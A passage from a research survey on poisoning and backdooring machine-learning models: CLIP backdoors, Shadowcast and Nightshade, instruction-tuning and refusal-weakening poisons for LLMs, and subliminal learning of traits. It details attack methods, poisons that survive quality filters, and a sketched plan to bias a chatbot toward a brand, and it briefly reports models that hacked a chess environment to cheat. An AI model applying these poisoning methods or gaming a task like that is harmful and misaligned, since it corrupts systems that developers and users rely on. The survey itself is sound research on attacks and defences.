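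The optimised poisons were also harder to filter out. When the defender used the pretrained model to find and remove 2,000 suspicious pairs before training, BadCLIP still succeeded 89% of the time and BadNet 70%. Yang and colleagues' proposed filter would probably perform poorly too, because it measures the similarity that the attacker has optimised. A person looking at the pairs would still see that the captions are wrong.

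Liang and colleagues optimise the patch on OpenAI's released CLIP and then train that same model on the poisons, so attacker and victim start from the same weights. In their main threat model, the attacker controls this training and then publishes the infected model, which is the tampering threat from the first section. But the researchers use CLIP's standard training procedure, so the attacker could instead release the poisoned dataset and wait for a victim to train on it.

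In all the main experiments, the victim starts from the same weights the attacker used, so the experiments don't measure how much the attack depends on knowing those weights. If the weights differed, the patch might be no better than an arbitrary one. The results for BadNet suggest that the attack would still plant a backdoor, but that clean fine-tuning would remove more of it.

The comparison also gives no success rate for the patch on unpoisoned CLIP. If the patch already makes that model classify images as bananas, some of BadCLIP's durability comes from the patch fooling the model at test time rather than from poisoning. This matters most for the last column, because a classifier built on unpoisoned CLIP might be vulnerable to the same patch.

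### Vision-language models: Shadowcast

In *Shadowcast*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2024) used a known encoder to make poisoned images with correct captions. In one test, they tried to make LLaVA-1.5 identify photos of Donald Trump as Joe Biden. They took photos of Biden, changed each pixel by at most 8 of 255 levels so that the encoder's features matched those of a Trump photo, and wrote captions that named Biden. The method uses the Feature Collision objective, with captions in place of class labels.

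The attacker needs the image encoder but not the language model, because the language model receives only the image's features. Someone who has downloaded the right CLIP encoder could therefore craft poisons for any vision-language model that keeps that encoder frozen, without knowing which language model the developer chose.

The victim fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 on 3,500 clean image-caption pairs, training the language model with LoRA. With 50 poisoned samples added, the model identified Trump as Biden in over 95% of new Trump photos. A similar attack made it mistake a car's check-engine light for a low-fuel light over 80% of the time. The poisoned samples didn't noticeably lower scores on two general benchmarks.

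Xu and colleagues also tried to change how the model describes a subject, for example making it describe hamburgers and fries as healthy. The results of another such test, which presents video games as good for physical health, are harder to interpret because LLaVA-1.5 already gave the attacker's preferred answer for about half of the test photos after training on clean data alone.

Xu and colleagues tested an attacker without the victim's encoder by crafting poisons on two other vision-language models, InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-v2, and using them against LLaVA-1.5. The attack was weaker overall but usually still worked. Success rose with the number of poisons, except on the junk-food task with poisons from MiniGPT-v2, where adding more didn't consistently help. Poisons crafted on LLaVA-1.5 also lost some of their effect on MiniGPT-v2. The paper plots these results without giving exact rates,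 so the size of the drop is uncertain, but the drop seems less complete than in the frozen-encoder benchmark.

One possible reason is that Shadowcast targets a concept rather than a single photo. Each poison imitates a different Trump photo, and the test uses 200 others that the attacker didn't have, so the poisons have to capture something common to all photos of Trump. Another encoder is more likely to recognise that than the exact features of one image.

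A later comparison supports the idea that the attack depends on a coherent concept. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders for Large Vision Language Models* (2025) reproduced Shadowcast's high success rate (86%) when the images were all of golden retrievers, but the rate was 3.4% with randomly chosen images. The lower figure shows a limit of the attack rather than a failed replication, since Xu and colleagues never claimed that it worked for unrelated images.

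Researchers have also attacked newer models and later stages of training. *DPOison-VL* (2026) uses the Biden and Trump photos to poison preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The targets are versions of Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5, mostly trained with LoRA.

### Image generators: Nightshade

In *Nightshade*, Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) poisoned image generators so that a prompt for one thing, such as a dog, produces another, such as a cat. They start with a real photo of a dog and its correct caption, then change the pixels so that the generator's features for the photo match its features for a generated picture of a cat. They use a measure of visual similarity to limit the change, so the photo still looks like a dog. A generator trained on enough of these altered photos with their captions learns to associate the word "dog" with the features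 of cats.

The attacker uses the generator's own image network for this, not CLIP's image encoder. Nightshade therefore tests what an attacker can learn from a public generator, even though some of the generators use CLIP to encode their prompts.

Shan and colleagues updated three public generators on 100,000 new image-caption pairs each and trained a fourth, smaller one from scratch. For each victim, they compared poisons crafted on a clean copy of the same model with poisons crafted on each of the other three. The table shows their results for 200 poisons alongside Shadowcast's results for 50.

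| Victim | Success with the victim's own model | Success with another model |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, Trump as Biden | over 95% | lower overall, no exact rate |
| LLaVA-1.5, engine light as fuel light | over 80% | lower overall, no exact rate |
| Stable Diffusion V2 | 87% | 76–85% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 91% | 72–80% |
| DeepFloyd | 90% | 79–90% |
| Small generator trained from scratch | 96% | 87–90% |

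The last row is weak evidence about public checkpoints, because an attacker wouldn't normally have a clean copy of a model that the victim trains from scratch. For the three public generators, success averages 89% with the victim's own weights and 81% without them. That gap is about nine points, compared with 75 for Bullseye Polytope on frozen ResNet-18 encoders. The choice of substitute also matters. Poisons crafted on Stable Diffusion XL worked as well against DeepFloyd as those crafted on DeepFloyd itself.

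However, the two gaps measure different things. Bullseye Polytope succeeds only if the victim model gives one photo a particular label. Nightshade counts a generated image as a success if a CLIP classifier assigns it to a concept other than the one in the prompt, which happens less than 8% of the time without poison. Nightshade's gap might also be wider with fewer poisons, because 200 may be enough to bring every version of the attack close to its maximum success rate. Shan and colleagues found that about 50 poisons achieved 70–80% success with the victim's own model, but they tested transfer only with 200.

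An attacker with no model can still corrupt a generator with ordinary mislabelled photos. Reaching a success rate of about 85% on the public generators took 750 of these poisons, compared with fewer than 200 for Nightshade. Access to some generator therefore makes each poison several times more effective, but access to the target generator itself adds much less.

The poison also outlasted the effect on CLIP that Yang and colleagues removed in 50 steps. A copy of Stable Diffusion V2 poisoned with 500 images still produced the wrong thing 84% of the time after training on another 200,000 clean pairs.

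Developers often use CLIP-like models to remove web images that don't match their captions. Such a filter found 89% of the mislabelled photos but only 47% of the Nightshade poisons, and wrongly removed 10% of clean pairs in each case. Removing the poisons it found lowered the attack's success by less than four points. Shan and colleagues suggest that Nightshade's changes hardly affect CLIP's features because a generator's image network learns to reconstruct fine detail, whereas CLIP learns to match images with text. CLIP therefore still matches a poisoned dog photo with its caption. So poisons that transfer between generators may not transfer from a generator to CLIP.

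Shan and colleagues released Nightshade as an app for artists who want to deter companies from training on their work without permission, and people downloaded it 250,000 times in the first five days. These artists don't know which company will collect their images or which model it will train, so the app must work nearly as well on unknown generators as on known ones.

### Altering inputs is not poisoning

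Models fine-tuned from CLIP can also share weaknesses with it at test time, when an attacker alters the input to a finished model. *Bridging the Task Gap* (Liu, Liang et al., 2025) studied CLIP and DenseCLIP, an object detector fine-tuned from it. Changes optimised on CLIP almost destroyed its ability to match images with captions, but lowered the detector's score only from 24.0 to 20.3. Changes optimised on the detector reduced its score to zero, but lowered CLIP's matching accuracy only from 46.2% to 42.1%. An attacker with both models could find one set of changes that lowered the detector's score to 5.1 and CLIP's accuracy to 0.2%.

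*VEAttack* (2025) found similarly weak transfer from the image encoders of mPLUG-Owl2 and Qwen-VL to other vision-language models. The encoders' features formed separate clusters, which the paper attributes to developers heavily adapting each encoder. If so, an attacker who knows only the original public encoder may know less about these models than about LLaVA-1.5.

We can't infer from these experiments whether poisons would transfer. An altered input that only has to break a model can move an image's features almost anywhere, but a targeted poison has to move them to a particular place. A poison also has to affect training, and the victim's other data may counteract it. But an attacker can plant many poisons and needs only their combined effect to carry over, so poisoning may succeed even if transfer at test time is weak.

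### Poisoning CLIP's original training

Some researchers poison the original training of a CLIP model instead of later fine-tuning. The victim then starts from random weights, so the attacker has no finished checkpoint to copy. Liang and colleagues cite such an attack by Nicholas Carlini and Andreas Terzis, which planted a backdoor by poisoning only 0.01% of the data.

*ToxicTextCLIP* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who knows nothing about the victim's architecture, training procedure or weights, but the attack uses public CLIP encoders. To make a model misclassify an image, it pairs the image with captions for the class the attacker wants. It uses CLIP to separate the words in each candidate caption that name the class from those that describe the background, prefers captions whose background fits the class, and generates further captions from the best candidates. Without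 a trigger, the poisoning succeeded in up to 95.83% of cases. With a trigger phrase in the text, the first result was the attacker's choice up to 98.68% of the time.

Here the attacker uses the public model as a general guide to which images and texts belong together. Another image-text model might work as well, and the attacker doesn't need to predict the victim's features exactly. A firm that trained its own CLIP from scratch therefore couldn't prevent this attack just by keeping its weights private.

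## Does knowing the base language model make fine-tuning poisons stronger?

Knowing a language model's exact weights seems to help a poisoner much less than knowing a frozen image encoder does. Text optimised for one model has usually kept much of its effect when researchers tested it on others, and plain text made without the victim's weights often works very well too. But the evidence is thin, and the attacks that need the most precise control have hardly been tested on a second model.

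### Choosing words with a known model

An attacker can improve an image poison by making thousands of tiny changes to its pixels. Text doesn't allow tiny changes, because a language model reads tokens from a fixed vocabulary and nothing lies halfway between two tokens. The model does turn each token w into a list of numbers, its embedding e(w), so the attacker can still compute a gradient. If g is the gradient of the attacker's loss with respect to the embedding at one position, replacing w with another token s changes the loss by roughly

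(e(s) − e(w)) · g

The attacker can use this gradient to rank every token in the vocabulary as a possible substitute. But the estimate is reliable only for small changes, and the embeddings of two tokens can be far apart. Several promising swaps may also combine into nonsense that a person or a filter would catch. The attacker therefore gets only candidate substitutions from the gradient and has to run the model to check them.

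Some newer methods treat each position as a mixture of all tokens during the search and pick a single token at the end. Others keep the text fluent by having a second language model write whole texts and using the known model only to score them.

The attacker also needs to predict what a training example will do. Gradient matching, which also works for images, is one way. Influence estimates are a refinement that predicts the effect of one training example on one behaviour. Let f(θ) measure the behaviour, for example the log-probability of the reply the attacker wants. Giving an example z slightly more weight in training changes f, per unit of extra weight, by about

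−∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z; θ)

Here L is the training loss on z, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss on the whole training set. H accounts for how much the rest of the data limits each change to the weights. Without H, the formula is the negative dot product of two gradients. The attacker can use the estimate to pick which examples to alter, as *Attacks against Abstractive Text Summarization Models through Lead Bias and Influence Functions* (2024) does for models that summarise text. Differentiating once more shows which edits to z would raise f.

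As with images, the attacker can compute these gradients at the public weights. *Synthetic Text Generation for Training Large Language Models via Gradient Matching* (2025) uses the same idea for a harmless purpose, generating readable text whose gradient at the pretrained weights matches that of real data. It proves that training on this text ends close to where training on the real data would. The paper uses the pretrained weights because fine-tuning is often short and changes a model less than pretraining does.

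### An early test on sentiment classifiers

In *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020) used gradient-guided token swaps against RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT. The victim fine-tuned RoBERTa to label film reviews as positive or negative, and the attacker wanted it to label any review mentioning a certain film as positive.

The plain version of the attack adds negative sentences about the film, labelled "positive". With 50 of these among 67,439 training examples, the attack succeeded 100% of the time for each of the three phrases tested. For the optimised version, Wallace and colleagues started from the same kind of sentence and replaced tokens until no part of the film's title remained. With 50 of these concealed poisons, the attack succeeded 49% of the time for the film title. Accuracy on ordinary reviews fell by at most 0.1 percentage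 points.

Optimisation therefore made the attack weaker but harder to trace, because a victim who searched the training data for the film's title would find none of the poisons. The attack had the same tradeoff when the victim fine-tuned a language model on about 50,000 online comments. With 150 concealed poisons, nearly 20% of the model's statements about a chosen product were negative.

The attacker in these tests didn't know the victim's final weights. Wallace and colleagues averaged the gradients over several clean models, trained with different random seeds and stopped at different times, then tested the poisons on new training runs. They kept the architecture the same because they thought an attacker could probably guess it. Concealed poisons can therefore still work when the attacker doesn't know the seed, but the tests don't show how well they would work on a different base model.

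### What exact weights make possible

Thrush, Park and colleagues (2026) demonstrate the most precise control so far in *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target*. They trained a language model to paraphrase Wikipedia articles so that another model, GPT-2, would change in a chosen way when trained on the paraphrases. To score each paraphrase, they simulated GPT-2's training and differentiated through all of it. In one test, they aimed to draw a QR code in the weights of GPT-2's output layer. After 96 training steps on 98,304 paraphrases, the signs of the weight changes in a 21-by-21 patch formed a code that a phone could scan. In a smaller version of the test, the paraphrases still looked like ordinary encyclopaedia text.

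This would be very hard to do without the exact weights. The position of each weight is largely an accident of pretraining, so there is no obvious reason why the same paraphrases would draw anything in another model. Thrush and colleagues did train a version of Llama 3.2 on text from a generator optimised for a different model, but the two models were closely related. They were also only trying to improve the model's French, German, Italian or Spanish, and text in the right language would help almost any model with that.

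The attacker in this experiment needed to know how the victim would train the model, as well as its weights. The paraphrases failed when Thrush and colleagues simulated training with plain gradient descent instead of Adam, the optimiser that most language-model developers use. With a single simulated step of plain gradient descent, their method reduces to the dot product of gradients used in simple influence estimates. In the smaller test, where the goal was a 42-pixel picture, only a simulation of all 96 steps with Adam produced a perfect copy. The paraphrases made up the victim's whole training set, whereas a poisoner usually controls a small part of it.

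Rosser, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *Infusion*, tested a more realistic share of poisons. They used influence estimates to choose 100 training examples and decide how to edit them. On small images, this raised the probability of the attacker's label in all 2,000 trials, and the model's top prediction matched that label in 37% of them, up from 10%. For language, they trained an 8-million-parameter model on children's stories. They edited about 19 tokens in each of 100 of the 64,000 stories used in the last stretch of training, to make the model favour one animal's name over another's. The probabilities mostly shifted in the intended direction, but the top prediction changed at only about 0.1% of the relevant positions.

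The attacker had the exact weights from which this last stretch of training began, so not knowing the model doesn't explain the weak result. Rosser and colleagues attribute it to errors in the influence estimates and the difficulty of optimising over tokens. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates for large language models only weakly predicted what happened when researchers removed or reweighted the examples. Rosser and colleagues also found that the effects faded with longer training. They tested transfer to another architecture only for images, where it was weak and inconsistent.

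### Poisons that need no weights

In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) attacked models that learn to follow instructions from a large collection of tasks. They considered that gradient-based methods required too much compute for models with more than 10 billion parameters, so they searched existing text for good poisons instead of writing new ones.

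Wan and colleagues started from a linear classifier that counts words. In such a classifier, a training example changes a phrase's weight most when it contains the phrase many times and the classifier's prediction for it is badly wrong. They therefore looked for texts that repeated the chosen phrase and were labeled "positive" but that a language model rated as strongly negative. The attacker trains this language model and uses only its outputs. They wrote that the victim's exact weights would be ideal for this step, but they assumed the attacker doesn't have them.

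The victim models were versions of the language model T5, fine-tuned on about 5,000 examples from ten datasets. As few as 100 mislabelled poisons had a strong effect. With enough of them, models with 3 billion and 11 billion parameters labelled nearly 100% of negative texts containing the trigger phrase as positive, averaged over 13 tasks they had never been trained on. The attacker can also use correctly labelled poisons, which tend to be only mildly positive texts.

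Wan and colleagues didn't repeat the attack using the victim model's weights, so they can't say how much stronger it would have been. But the attack already succeeded almost every time, so knowing the weights could at best reduce the number of poisons needed or make them harder to find.

Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026), in *Localize-and-Detect*, used even simpler poisons. They made 216 poisoned models by adding 10, 30 or 50 poisoned examples to 1,000 clean ones. In each set of poisons, the replies to one kind of task contained a chosen name, sentence or type of content. The attacker could only add data, and the study used the same designs for both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. According to Li and colleagues' survey of fine-tuning security, researchers most often assume that the attacker can add training data but can't access the weights.

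### Crafting on one model and attacking another

*High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing the black-box gap for text. The attacker wants a chat model to stop refusing harmful requests. To do this, the attacker uses another language model to rewrite the poisons repeatedly and keeps the versions whose gradients on a known model are most similar to those of openly harmful examples. The attacker also favours texts rated highly by a quality scorer, a model that developers use to decide which training data to keep.

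Li, Chen and colleagues fully fine-tuned each victim model on 100 poisons and 1,900 clean examples, using either all 2,000 or only the 10% with the highest quality scores. Another model then rated the victim's answers to 330 harmful requests on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5. The table compares poisons crafted on the victim itself with poisons crafted on Llama-2-7B. The last column shows results for unoptimised harmful examples.

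| Victim and filtering | Clean data only | Poisons crafted on the victim | Poisons crafted on Llama 2 | Plain harmful examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B, no filter | 2.20 | 3.42 | 2.85 | 4.36 |
| Qwen2-7B, 90% removed | 1.69 | 3.43 | 2.85 | 1.69 |
| Llama-3-8B, no filter | 2.74 | 3.94 | 3.97 | 4.64 |
| Llama-3-8B, 90% removed | 1.73 | 4.01 | 4.05 | 1.69 |

Poisons were more effective against Qwen2 when they were crafted on Qwen2 itself. Without a filter, they raised its harm score by 1.22 points over clean data, compared with 0.65 for poisons crafted on Llama 2. Each score has a standard error of about 0.1, so the difference is too large to be explained by the choice of the 330 requests, but another training run might give a different gap. For Llama 3, the attacker gained nothing from having the victim's weights. Across all combinations of three crafting models and three victims,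 changing the crafting model moved a victim's score by between 0.11 and 0.74 points.

This experiment holds the victim, the method and the number of poisons fixed, and changes only the model the attacker uses to craft the poisons. But the attack's goal, weakening refusals, may transfer between models unusually easily. The poisons started out as harmful examples, and chat models from different developers are trained to refuse similar requests, so text that weakens one model's refusals will probably weaken another's. A backdoor or a false belief about one product might depend more on the exact weights. The work described here doesn't include the same comparison for such a narrow goal.

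The other evidence comes from a method for protecting writing from unauthorized training. *TextCloak* (Zhao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) rewrites text so that people can still use it but a language model trained on it gets worse at the task. This is the text version of the unlearnable images in the third section. The system rewrites the questions in a dataset, fine-tunes copies of Qwen3-8B on the results, and learns to produce the rewrites that do the most damage. The table shows how many points lower models scored after training on the rewritten text instead of the original. Each task had four victim models besides Qwen3-8B, and these varied by task.

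| Task | Qwen3-8B (used for crafting) | Four other models, range | Four other models, mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 54.2 | 10.9–45.8 | 25 |
| MATH (mathematics) | 4.0 | 3.5–6.9 | 5 |
| MMLU-Pro (mixed subjects) | 9.2 | 5.0–39.1 | 19 |
| RACE (reading comprehension) | 5.5 | 1.3–18.9 | 12 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 7.3 | 6.3–46.9 | 24 |
| MedQA (medicine) | 26.1 | 6.3–27.4 | 13 |

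The text did more damage to Qwen3-8B than it did to the other models on average in two of the six tasks, and less in the other four. Averaged over all six tasks, the drop was 17.7 points for Qwen3-8B and about 16 for the others. These results show no consistent advantage from knowing the victim's base model.

This comparison is weaker than the one by Li, Chen and colleagues because it changes the victim instead of the crafting model, and some victims may be more fragile. Adding five random tokens to the end of each question lowered Qwen3-14B's MMLU-Pro score by 43.3 points, a larger drop than TextCloak caused. The other models' HumanEval scores are also rough, because they move in steps of about three points. Measuring the gap properly would require crafting a second set of rewrites on a model such as Llama-3.1-8B and testing both sets on the same victims.

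### Fewer poisons, or less conspicuous ones

Optimising poisons on a known model could also reduce the number an attacker needs. In image generators, Nightshade needed several times fewer poisons than mislabelled photos did. The text experiments don't show a similar reduction. With 50 poisons each, the plain attack by Wallace and colleagues beat their optimised one. In the comparison by Li, Chen and colleagues, plain harmful examples also did more damage than optimised ones when nobody filtered the data. No study here measures how many poisons an attacker needs with and without knowing the victim's base model.

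An attacker who knows the base model might also need fewer poisons simply because they can test them first. Someone who writes poisons by hand can fine-tune a copy of the public model on them, see whether they work, and adjust the wording or the number. This could matter a lot, since success varies greatly between models. In tests by Wan and colleagues, the 3-billion-parameter model misclassified more than twice as many texts as the 770-million-parameter one after training on the same number of poisons. In their survey, Li and colleagues tested a backdoor meant to spread from one language to others. The backdoor failed completely on models with 1 to 4 billion parameters, although earlier work had reported near-perfect success on larger models. An attacker who knew the base model could find this out in advance, though nobody has measured how much such testing helps.

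Optimisation helps the attacker most clearly by making the poisons harder to find. In the filtering experiment, removing the lowest-scoring 30% of the data eliminated 94% of the plain harmful examples, and removing 90% eliminated all of them. More than 90% of the optimised poisons survived even the strictest filter. Because that filter removed so much clean data, the poisons also made up a larger share of what was left.

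However, the attacker doesn't need the victim's weights to get past this filter. The poisons survive because the attacker optimised them for a quality scorer, which is a separate model. They also survived two other scorers much better than the plain examples did. The victim's weights help only with keeping the text harmful while it becomes more polished, and the table shows that the attacker can often use a different model for this.

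Poisons that began as harmless text were far less useful. Without a filter, they changed the harm scores of Llama 2 and Qwen2 by at most 0.1 points compared with training on clean data, and raised Llama 3's by 0.31. So even an attacker with the exact weights had trouble turning harmless text into an effective poison when the poison made up 5% of the training set. TextCloak did much better with fluent text, but its goal was only to make the victim models worse in general. When a fifth of the training data was rewritten text and the rest came from a similar clean dataset, accuracy on the science questions fell from 91.2% to 40.8%.

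Wan and colleagues found that victims could remove many poisons by discarding the training examples with the highest loss, though this also removed a moderate amount of clean data. An attacker with the base model could estimate those losses beforehand and avoid poisons with the highest loss, much as BadCLIP's optimised patch helped its poisons get past a filter. But high loss is part of what makes these poisons effective, so avoiding detection this way would probably make the attack less successful.

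Text generated by another language model can also carry a hidden signal. Subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's seemingly unrelated outputs, seems to work only when the two models share a base. But the attack in *Phantom Transfer* (2026) worked for nearly all the pairs of models tested.

### Poisoning during pretraining

Results on pretraining are less relevant to public checkpoints, because a victim that pretrains its own model doesn't start from one. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) argues that poisoning later stages of training is more potent but less practical, because companies often check fine-tuning data by hand, whereas pretraining datasets are too large to check fully. Rosser and colleagues cite that paper for the finding that poisoning as little as 0.001% of the pretraining data can plant a backdoor that survives later safety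 training.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), by Souly, Rando and colleagues, found that the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs barely changes as models get larger. Larger models usually train on more data, so the attacker can succeed by poisoning a smaller share of it. The poisons openly demonstrate the behaviour the attacker wants, and the attacker doesn't have to optimise them against any model's weights.

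Text can change a model's behavior even when nobody intended it as an attack. *Small edits, large models* (2026) found that 125 Wikipedia edits by a small group of volunteers measurably changed how language models behaved on the topics of those edits.

An attacker can still use a public model as a guide, as with CLIP. *Winter Soldier* (2025) uses a pretrained language model and gradient matching to craft text that teaches a model a secret sequence without containing it. Rosser and colleagues suggest that attackers could likewise craft poisons on open-weight models for use against private models trained on similar data, but their evidence for this comes from small image classifiers.

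## Why can a model's outputs poison other models built on the same base?

Most of the text poisons in the last section show the behaviour the attacker wants, or at least mention its subject. In subliminal learning, the training data seem unrelated to the trait they pass on. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) demonstrated and named this effect in *Subliminal Learning*.

Researchers gave one copy of a language model, the teacher, a system prompt (standing instructions) to love owls. They asked the teacher to continue short lists of numbers and discarded any reply that contained anything but numbers in the right format. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model, the student, on the remaining lists, without the system prompt. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named owls much more often than before the fine-tuning.

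In tests with GPT-4.1, student models trained on a teacher model's numbers named the teacher's favourite animal or tree over 60% of the time, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026). The figure was 12% when the teacher had no favourite, so training on numbers doesn't explain the effect by itself. Cloud and colleagues got similar results when the teacher wrote code or worked through maths problems. They also found that a teacher that gave harmful answers passed on that tendency, even after they removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. They read many of the examples and had other language models search for the traits, but neither method reliably detected them.

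### The same base, or a close relative

Numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher changed the preferences of GPT-4.1 nano students but not those of students built on Qwen2.5. This suggests that the trait isn't a hidden meaning in the numbers, which any capable model might learn. Cloud and colleagues also found that the trait generally didn't pass between different GPT models. The exception was GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which affected each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint.

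This exception matters for an attacker who knows only roughly where the victim's training starts. If GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o do share a checkpoint, the effect survived the further training that made them different models. A teacher made from a well-known public model might therefore also work on victims that start from one of its fine-tuned versions.

The journal version of the paper, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (*Nature*, April 2026), states the condition more loosely, as the "same (or behaviourally matched)" base models. This wording allows for pairs like GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which aren't identical but may respond to inputs in much the same way.

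### Why a shared start helps

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain the effect. It is easiest to derive for a student that minimises squared error. Let f(x; θ) be the model's output scores for an input x, θ₀ the shared starting weights, and Δ_T the small change that gave the teacher its trait. If J records how strongly each output responds to each weight at θ₀, the teacher's outputs are roughly

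f(x; θ₀ + Δ_T) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + JΔ_T

The student starts at θ₀ and tries to match the teacher's outputs by minimising

½‖f(x; θ) − f(x; θ₀ + Δ_T)‖²

At θ₀, the gradient of this loss is about −JᵀJΔ_T. One step with learning rate η therefore changes the student's weights by

Δ_S = ηJᵀJΔ_T

The inner product of the two changes is

Δ_T · Δ_S = η‖JΔ_T‖² ≥ 0

The student's first step therefore can't move it away from the teacher, and moves it at least partly in the teacher's direction unless the teacher's change has no effect on the outputs for x. This holds whatever x is about, even if x is a request for random numbers.

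Suppose the teacher acquired its trait through a small gradient step, Δ_T = −ε∇L, where L is a loss that falls as the trait gets stronger. The student's step then changes L by about

∇L · Δ_S = −(η/ε)‖JΔ_T‖²

This is never positive, so L tends to fall for the student too, although the student has seen no example of the trait.

Consider a model with only two weights. Its preference for owls is measured by a score equal to the first weight, and its score for the number 7 is the sum of both weights. Training the teacher to prefer owls raises the first weight by 1, which also raises its score for 7 by 1. Training a student from the same base to match this higher score for 7 raises both of its weights equally, so its owl score rises too. In a separately trained model, the score for 7 might instead be the second weight minus the first. Training that student to raise its score for 7 would lower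 the first weight, and its owl score would fall.

In general, if the student starts from other weights θ₀′ and its outputs respond to them according to J′, the inner product becomes

Δ_T · Δ_S = η(J′Δ_T) · [f(x; θ₀ + Δ_T) − f(x; θ₀′)]

This can be positive or negative. The bracket also contains every difference between the two models that predates the teacher's trait, and those differences may be much larger than the trait's effect.

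A student can learn the trait even if its starting weights aren't identical to the teacher's. Swapping two neurons in a network, along with all their connections, reorders the weights but doesn't change the network's outputs or how it responds to training. A student that starts from the rearranged copy would learn the trait just as well. Matching outputs alone are not enough, because two models can give the same score for 7 and still change differently when training raises that score.

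### From the theorem to real models

In practice, student models usually learn from the teacher's sampled tokens rather than its scores. The argument still holds on average, because the usual training loss only inserts a matrix between Jᵀ and J that can't make the inner product negative. Discarding some of the teacher's replies can change that average.

The theorem also covers only one small step, and *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that later steps need not keep moving the student towards the teacher. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) measured what happens over many steps in a small classifier of handwritten digits. The student never saw a digit during training and learnt only to match some extra outputs of the teacher that have no assigned meaning, yet it classified 55% of digits correctly on average. On 78% of steps,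 its training gradient pointed in a direction that improved digit classification. The alignment was very weak, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075, but over many steps it was apparently enough to produce this accuracy.

A more awkward problem for the theorem is that the owl-loving teacher has the same weights as the student and differs only in its system prompt, so there is no Δ_T. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) argues that such a prompt acts much like a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to the model's internal activations, and that the student learns to reproduce that vector. Adding a fixed vector is similar to changing some weights, so the theorem's reasoning would roughly apply. In tests with Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo-3-7B, adding these vectors most reliably helped a model predict the teacher's text when the vector and the text came from the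 same model.

Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, dispute part of this account. They found the teacher's steering vector in students when the teacher had been steered directly, but not when it had been prompted. They agree that the signal depends on arbitrary details of the weights, and they tested this by adding random noise to a model's weights before using it as both teacher and student. The noise made the effect 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama, whereas it should have weakened the effect if the numbers carried meaning.

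### How much the shared start matters

A poisoner can exploit this effect with little effort if the victim's base model is public. Suppose the marketplace firm builds a customer chatbot by fine-tuning an open-weight model on a free dataset of ready-made answers. An attacker could download the same model, prompt it to favour a certain brand, have it answer thousands of unrelated questions, remove the answers that mention the brand, and publish the rest. The attacker wouldn't need the firm's own data or any gradients.

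The attack depends heavily on choosing the right base. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained two models on the same million number lists, written by a Qwen2.5-7B teacher with a preference for cats. The Qwen2.5-7B student then named cats in 57–80% of its answers, depending on the training settings. The Llama-3.1-8B student did so in only a few percent, up from none in 1,000 before training. The experiment changes the victim instead of the teacher, so it doesn't quite measure the black-box gap, but the difference between the students is far larger and more consistent than the differences for ordinary text poisons.

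Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) challenge the claim that a shared start is necessary in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They used families of small language models that differ in only one respect, such as their initial random weights or the order of their pretraining data. For each kind of pair, they trained many students on a teacher's numbers and measured the share that preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every control student did. Chance alone would rarely put this share above 5%. The last column covers only the students that beat every control, and gives their median increase in the probability of naming the animal, in percentage points.

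| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median increase |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia and OLMo, two architectures | 14% | 2.5 |

The trait can also pass between separately trained models, but usually much more weakly than between models built on the same base. The largest increase between Pythia models that shared neither initial weights nor data order was 61.1 points, so an attacker without the right base might still succeed by luck. However, the strongest results across Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability, which a victim would probably notice.

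A student's own starting checkpoint isn't always its best teacher. Tang and colleagues found that numbers from one intermediate Pythia checkpoint affected later checkpoints more than they affected that checkpoint itself. They also found that much of the effect can come from how often the teacher starts a list with each number. When they replaced every number in the lists with a random draw from that distribution, the lists kept 40–92% of the effect in Pythia models and 5–36% in OLMo models.

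In another experiment, the student generated the training text itself and learnt from the teacher's probabilities for each next token. Same-model pairs then had no consistent advantage. But an attacker who can only plant data can't use this method, because the victim would have to run the attacker's model during training.

### More complex traits

*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested traits that are harder to teach than a fondness for owls, which is harmless and can be produced with a short prompt. Both teachers and students were versions of Qwen. One teacher learnt to predict the outputs of a small neural network with random weights, a skill that no model could have picked up in pretraining. Another answered in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. A third cheated in a chess environment where a model can win only by hacking the game. The table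 shows how much of each trait the students acquired from unrelated text or numbers.

| Trait | Base model | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting a random network (R²) | almost no valid answers | 0.92 | 0.38 |
| Counting letters in a phrase | 27.3% | 95.2% | 59.8% |
| Backdoor: French after a female name | 0% | 95.5% | 23.5% |
| Attempting to cheat at chess | 10.9% | nearly 100% | 58.3% |

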